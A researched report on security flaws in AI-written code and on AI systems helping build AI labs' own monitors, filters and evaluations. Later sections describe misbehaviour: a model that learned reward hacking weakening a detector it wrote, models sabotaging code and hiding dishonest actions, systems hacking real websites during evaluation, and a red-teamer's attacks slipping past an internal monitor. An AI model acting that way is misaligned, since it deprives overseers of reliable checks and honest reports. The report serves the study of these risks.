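He first tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 on 59 short Python tasks from a benchmark called DualGauge. The number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 (44.1%) to 46 (78.0%). He then tested Claude Opus 4.5 on BaxBench, which attacks complete web applications. Among the applications that worked, the share that withstood every exploit rose from 65% to 86%.

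The BaxBench result is less impressive in absolute numbers.

| BaxBench, 28 applications | Standard prompt | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 26 | 21 |
| Worked and withstood every exploit | 17 | 18 |

The requirements produced only one more application that was both working and secure. The percentage of working applications that were secure rose mainly because fewer applications worked, often because the code was stricter than the tests were designed for. On DualGauge, the number of programs that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18 of 59, but that difference could be due to chance.

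Farinha was testing his own manual, and he says no domain experts have reviewed its content. His search of the code found many more measures such as login lockouts when the model had the requirements, but he warns that finding them doesn't show that they work.

This matters because his method encourages the model to label its safeguards. In the BaxBench test, 27 of the 28 programs written with the requirements cited requirement numbers in their comments. These labels help a reviewer find the code for each requirement, but they could also make an empty function look official. On DualGauge, where an AI model judges the test results, the judge twice justified passing a security test by citing a requirement number in the program's comments. It also passed every security test for two programs that hadn't run properly, and both programs are counted among the 46 successes.

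### Agents forget fixes and copy their surroundings

Guo and colleagues found that coding agents don't learn from fixing a vulnerability the way a developer usually does. When shown a failing security test, agents fixed the problem 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of runs, almost exactly as often as agents that had never seen the problem.

None of the agents wrote down the fix for later without being asked. When the researchers asked for notes, the notes helped with variants of the same task but had no clear benefit on other tasks with the same type of vulnerability. Nearly half of the notes were about specific functions or data in the program the agent had just repaired.

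The researchers' own system, PRECEPT, has a library of security principles that it rewrites when the agent fails. It keeps a change only if new test runs show that the code has become more secure and still works. With PRECEPT, the same mistakes returned in 11.5% of runs, compared with 15.0% when agents relied on their own notes. But the system needs security tests to learn from, and most people who vibe code an application don't have any.

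Agents also learn from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and had agents rewrite it. They tested two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code had the check and 42% when it didn't. The average gap for five models was 35 percentage points.

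Telling the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Repairing the existing code therefore removes old flaws and also gives agents a better example to follow. This could help with incomplete change propagation. If every existing route has an access check, an agent that adds another route is more likely to include one. However, the C and C++ tests concerned memory errors, and in the study's web application tests, where the agents didn't need to use the neighbouring code, the average gap was only about 8 points.

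### More agents don't necessarily mean more checking

Many developers now divide a project among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that these teams often checked less than a single agent did.

In the main test, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between them. In one setup, a single agent worked alone. In the other, a project manager and eight programmers worked as a team. All the agents ran on the same Claude model.

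With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A model's results on one task are therefore of little use for predicting how a team of its agents will do on another.

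In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were less likely to fix it. In the researchers' analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The analysis used an AI model to read the agents' records, and the model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements.

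Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. Averaged over the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements increased the gain to 32 points.

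None of the tasks involved logins or permissions, and all of the models came from one company. Still, the problem resembles one in security code. An agent that has to protect a new group of routes has little reason to look at eleven old ones, but a safety lead would have a reason to. Naming a safety lead also takes little effort, so it seems worth trying before better evidence arrives.

### Defaults that make forgetting visible

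All of these remedies depend on an agent following instructions. In *Safe Coding*, a Google technical report, Kern (2025) argues that training developers and looking for bugs afterwards have not done enough to reduce several common kinds of vulnerability. Developers cause these by accident when they break unstated safety conditions, which may depend on the whole program. Coding agents have the same difficulty. An alternative is to design the platform so that data stays inaccessible when a developer or agent forgets a safeguard.

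Supabase (2026), the database service that many Lovable sites use, has made a change of this kind. Previously, visitors' browsers could reach every new table in the standard part of the database by default. If nobody added row-level rules, the application worked and anyone could read the data. Under the new default, browsers cannot reach a new table until somebody explicitly grants access. The new default began rolling out to new projects in May 2026 and is scheduled to follow for existing projects in October.

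Supabase says it changed the default because a person used to review each database change, while AI agents now create many tables that nobody checks. The new default also suits agents because they respond to errors. A missing grant causes an error, unlike a missing row-level rule, so the agent learns that it has to decide about access.

An agent can still make the wrong decision. Supabase's error message includes the command that grants access, and the agent could run it without also turning on row-level security. The application would then work, but the table would be open, as before. Existing tables also keep their current access, and the change doesn't fix incorrect row-level rules, such as those on Linkable. It mainly protects tables that no browser needs to reach and that somebody forgot to close.

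The token-checking task described earlier is probably the strongest evidence for secure defaults. The Python programs were far safer than those in Go and C because the Python library makes the programmer name a signing method. The same models wrote all the programs, so the library made far more difference than any of the prompts discussed here.

Large companies can build such defaults into their own tools. Meta (2025) describes using AI to find insecure code, replace it with calls to secure frameworks and monitor whether the company's code complies. The AI may overlook some of the old code, but the frameworks protect the code that has been moved to them.

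### Rules that the build enforces

Developers can also set up the build system, which turns source code into a finished program, to reject code that breaks certain rules. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) recommends writing AI code in strictly typed languages, in which a compiler checks, before a program runs, that its parts fit together. According to the paper, AI-written code in more permissive languages can "look plausible, run immediately, and fail silently".

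Deng and colleagues found a call to an encryption function that does not exist. A strict compiler would normally reject such a call, so it is a good remedy for this failure mode, the only one their replay left out. But the compiler would accept a password function that always returns "valid", because the function returns the right type of value.

Deng and colleagues go further and suggest turning common unstated requirements, such as checking permissions on the server, into rules that software enforces at every stage. For example, the build could fail if any route had no named access rule. That check would have exposed the eleven unprotected addresses in their example. It wouldn't show whether the named rule was correct, so the developer would still need negative tests.

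### Blocking the release

A release gate is a check that an application must pass before it goes live. Deng and colleagues recommend one that blocks a release when an agent has identified a risk but not dealt with it. In their experiment, this would have stopped at most about a fifth of the insecure runs, because in the rest the agents never mentioned the risk.

A release gate could catch more vulnerabilities if it required agents to review their own code for bugs. When Sun and colleagues had agents do this with vulnerable code they had written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. The request for self-review in the replay experiment helped far less, possibly because it was part of the original task. All of the code in Sun's test was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the gate would wrongly block a release.

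*VibeGuard* describes a working gate that checks the files a developer is about to publish for exposed source code, leftover passwords and similar mistakes. The gate made the right decision on all eight test projects, but the researcher had built them for the test, seven with obvious problems and one with none. It looks only for these kinds of mistakes and doesn't run the program, so it would pass a login page that accepts any password.

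Commercial app builders often make it optional to block publication over security problems. Lovable runs a 10-to-15-second scan whenever a user publishes an application, according to its documentation (Lovable, 2026). If the scan finds a critical problem, the user can still "publish anyway" unless an administrator has turned on blocking. Replit also has a setting that determines whether critical vulnerabilities block publication. Someone building alone, who may know little about security, therefore decides whether these problems block publication.

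Lovable's quick scan doesn't check the application's code for logic errors. A slower AI review does, and it is the scan most likely to notice a reversed login check like the one in the teaching app. It takes two to four minutes and never blocks publication, because people dislike waiting and AI reviewers raise false alarms. A sensible compromise would be to require the slower review only when a change affects logins or permissions.

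### Which causes does each remedy reach?

The table matches the main causes of ineffective safeguards with the remedies that seem most useful. Some matches are based on experiments, and others on how the remedy works.

| Cause | Most useful remedies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demo-oriented design | Asking for production-ready code; a hardening skill | The flaw still returned in 5 of 42 runs with either remedy |
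| Forgotten obligations | A gate that blocks on unfinished security work | The agent leaves no note |
| Incomplete change propagation | A build rule for every route; secure existing code; a safety lead | Every route has a rule, but one of the rules is wrong |
| Hallucinated functions | A strict compiler | The function exists but does something else |
| Repairs that weaken a check | Negative tests before release | The tests don't cover the weakened route |
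| Access rules nobody stated | Written requirements; defaults that deny access | Somebody grants access too broadly |
| Alerts that reach nobody | None of these | The monitor works and nobody reads its reports |

Combining remedies is an obvious next step, but the replay experiment changed only one thing at a time. If the production-ready prompt and the hardening skill worked independently, using both would reduce the rate to

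25.7% × (11.0 / 25.7) × (11.9 / 25.7) = 5.1%

If the two remedies mostly prevent the same flaws, the rate would stay close to 11%. Repairs that weaken a check were among the hardest cases for both, and the flaw still returned in 7 of 27 runs with each remedy. These cases need a negative test regardless of the prompt.

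## What happens when AI helps to build the safeguards on AI?

The companies that develop AI systems also write software to keep those systems in check, including monitors, filters, and evaluations that test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. These safeguards are ordinary programs, and AI now writes much of the code at these companies. People rely on the safeguards to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a faulty one can mislead them as well as fail to stop something harmful.

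### How much of this code does AI write?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code too, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figures are compatible, since an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it. Neither figure covers evaluations, monitors and filters separately.

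In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic writes that it used the model "extensively via Claude Code to debug its own evaluation infrastructure". Claude Code is the company's coding agent. The model was therefore working on the software that measured it. Staff also used it to analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic doesn't say in that passage whether the model wrote the evaluations or how much of their code it changed.

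Anthropic acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence the tests meant to reveal them. It didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of any in this model. The second reason is somewhat circular, because that finding presumably rests partly on evaluations the model had helped to debug. Anthropic adds that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, which would be a problem even if the model had no harmful goals.

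Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) listed "deployment safeguards" among the areas where staff were using its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models also do much of the checking. They grade evaluations, monitor training and employees' coding agents, and review proposed code changes. Such a safeguard can fail because the model misjudges what it reads, or because the surrounding code never sends it the right material.

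*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes most of the card as "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". This is probably too strong. In its Sabotage Risk Report for the same model, Anthropic says it trusts its AI evaluators mainly because people spent dozens of hours reading their output. For Mythos Preview, researchers spent tens of hours doing the same in key settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, or by other methods that didn't depend on the AI's scores. Someone who reads only the transcripts a monitor flags can find its false alarms but not its misses. The researchers found few important misses.

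### What is a monitor's silence worth?

A company that knows it has no monitor on some activity can check the activity by hand or forbid it. A company whose monitor does nothing will probably do neither, because the lack of alerts looks like good behaviour.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI agent is misbehaving, and a monitor catches misbehaviour 90% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, if the monitor stays silent, the chance of misbehaviour falls to

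(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) = 0.005

or 0.5%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the monitor does nothing at all. The chance that it would stay silent about misbehaviour is then 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 = 0.37, and silence lowers the chance of misbehaviour only to

(0.05 × 0.37) / (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95) = 0.019

or 1.9%, nearly four times as high.

If the monitor does nothing, the lack of an alert is no evidence, and the chance is still 5%. A company that trusts the monitor will put the chance at 0.5%. If the company knew it had no working monitor, it would at least put it at 5%.

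In this example, the silence also barely changes the chance that the monitor is dead, raising it from 30% to 31%. A harmless test event is far more informative, because if it sets off an alert, the monitor isn't dead and the chance of misbehaviour is back to 0.5%.

Real monitors produce many false alarms, so they help only if true alerts still reach a person. In February 2026, Anthropic used a Claude model to check at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of its employees. The model raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other Claude models discarded common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The first model caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, but Anthropic hadn't evaluated the filter that decided which of that model's flags to discard.

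By April, Anthropic had run one simple test of a later version of that second stage. Staff had carried out five attacks as an exercise, and the first stage caught all five. The company then mixed the five transcripts into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on to a researcher.

Four out of five is 80%, but with so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. In the invented example, the absence of an alert would lower the estimated chance of misbehaviour from 5% to about 1% if the monitor caught 80% of misbehaviour, but only to 3.7% if it caught 28%. Anthropic also says it regularly changes the second stage's filters without measuring how this affects what they catch.

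The second stage has missed real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computers by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second didn't pass them on to anyone, probably because it concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. However, the system as a whole brought several of the model's most dangerous actions to a researcher's attention, along with some instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

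In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed larger gaps. Its bioweapon filters didn't run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters may have worked perfectly everywhere else.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes another case in which AI systems had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. In three incidents, they hacked real websites. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large review of old records. Mowshowitz responds to the argument that monitoring would have revealed serious misbehaviour by asking, "So, are you sure you would notice?"

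Human error may explain both gaps, so they aren't evidence against AI-written code in particular. But they suggest that the chance of a safeguard enforcing nothing isn't negligible, even at a company that looks for and publishes its own mistakes.

### One fault in several layers

AI companies don't rely on a single safeguard. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a filter, a monitor and an automated reviewer each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

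0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now add a 10% chance that a single fault disables all three. The share becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.101

or about 10%, which is a hundred times as high and no better than one layer that works. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 10%. Reducing the chance of the shared fault to 1% would bring it down to 1.1%.

If the same model writes all three safeguards, they may share a fault. The model may misread a requirement the same way each time, or build all three on one helper function that contains a mistake. Human engineers also share code and assumptions, but one model can now write what several teams would once have written separately, so there are fewer chances for someone to read the requirement differently.

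Nobody seems to have measured how often AI-written safeguards fail together. The research described earlier on shared errors between models found correlations well below 1, so a fault that disables every safeguard is an extreme case. But those studies examined models' judgements, whereas a mistake in shared code can affect every safeguard that uses it.

Anthropic found a technical error that could have weakened several safeguards. The company generally avoids letting the code that rewards a model during training see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to keep things out of it. The error exposed the reasoning to that code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

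Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. Several of its monitors read that reasoning. If the model had learned to hide things there, they would all have become less effective at once, even if each one had been carefully tested.

Layers that work differently can still make up for one another's failures. In four exercises, Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, then checked whether its alignment audit, a set of tests for harmful goals and behaviour, would expose them. The audit succeeded in the first three and failed in the fourth, but the company's monitoring detected the fourth model's harmful behaviour.

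### Accident and intent

All of these failures can happen by accident. An agent that fails to protect an old route could also fail to connect a monitor to an old stream of traffic. A model might also weaken a safeguard on purpose, which is a separate worry.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat in training sometimes weakened a detector that researchers had asked it to write. The production models that Anthropic compared with it showed no misalignment on the same evaluations, meaning no behaviour that went against their developers' intentions. The finding is evidence that a model which has learned to cheat can weaken a safeguard it is asked to write, but not that the models people use do so.

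Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because they don't have Claude's weights or the details of its training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar experiment that Golechha, Black and Bloom ran on four open models for the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat on programming tasks, but the cheating didn't consistently lead to other misbehaviour.

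The results varied widely between tests. In one of the worst runs, a small model gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on a test about framing a colleague, but at most 5.5% of the time on the other three tests listed. The test closest to this section's question is about disrupting a monitor, and its rates ranged from 1% to 18% in the runs that Golechha and colleagues list.

Cheating may not be the whole explanation. In one version of the experiment, the models first trained on artificial documents that described ways to cheat. Two of the four became more misaligned after this training, before they had practised any cheating. Anthropic hadn't seen this in its own model. In another version, the largest model became less misaligned. All four models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers don't know whether the effect would be stronger or weaker in larger models.

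Deliberate faults are likely to be harder to catch by testing than accidental ones. A check left out by accident isn't hidden from the tests, so a good set of negative tests has a fair chance of exposing the omission. A model that deliberately built a faulty safeguard would have a reason to make it work wherever it expected a test. Tests that the model has neither written nor seen help to catch both kinds of fault, especially deliberate ones.

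### How strong are the reasons for less concern?

According to Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, staff still review code changes before they enter the company's shared codebases, which hold the large majority of the nontrivial code for model development and infrastructure. These codebases hold only some of the research code, so an experimental evaluation could escape review. Anthropic also runs automatic tests of its security rules where it thinks them appropriate. For example, if two machines shouldn't be able to exchange data, a negative test checks that they can't. The test works even if a reviewer read the code carelessly.

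Review at earlier stages is weaker. Most employees let Claude Code change files and run simple commands without asking them first. They still have to approve some other commands, but Anthropic thinks they become less careful because nearly all of those commands are harmless. That fits the earlier evidence that people approve plausible code without reading it closely.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the time available for review had stayed the same, reviewers would have had an eighth as much time for each line. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude.

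AI can take over some of the reviewing. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, claude.ai. That would be an improvement, because people had let all of those bugs through. But the estimate doesn't cover false alarms. Claude also writes most of the code, so author and reviewer may overlook the same things.

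Google DeepMind's 88% is only modestly reassuring. A person who steers a change has some idea of its purpose, which should help with unwritten requirements. But they can steer it without reading the finished code. Kenton Varda, for example, directed the work on Cloudflare's OAuth library and still missed a basic check.

Outside evaluators are another reason to be less concerned, especially when a company gives them inside access. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks red-teaming Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about.

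The current monitor stopped about three quarters of the METR tester's medium-effort strategies but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find and use such weaknesses reliably without being told about them, and it admits that its monitoring depends to a significant extent on secrecy. Someone without inside access would have struggled to learn any of this. Still, only one person did the testing, over three weeks, and the filters have kept changing.

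Tests can also cover less than they seem to. Three days after publishing the April report, Anthropic corrected its account of a separate exercise in which it had red-teamed its own monitoring of training. According to the changelog in its *Alignment Risk Update*, the exercise covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development in a catastrophic way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on unpublished material, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect changes that the reviewers had already taken into account. Inside access therefore seems to have had some effect,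 although the review assessed what the model could do, not whether the safeguards worked.

The last reason is that models rarely seem to misbehave on purpose. Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions in order to get around an obstacle, but it usually did so openly. Anthropic's monitoring found it being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million responses.

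That figure counts only what the monitoring caught. If the monitoring caught one case in ten, the true rate would still be below 20 in a million, so an ordinary level of misses would still leave the rate low. A kind of behaviour that the monitoring never detects would be a bigger problem, because its measured rate would be zero however often it happened.

Another reason for caution is that leading models sabotaged code or mislabelled data in experiments described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). These case studies don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary work.

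In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, calls the increase precautionary. The caution seems justified, since some of those arguments depend on monitoring that Anthropic knows is incomplete. Even if "very low" were correct, it would cover only harm that models cause through misalignment, because Anthropic excludes honest mistakes, such as a forgotten check, from this estimate.
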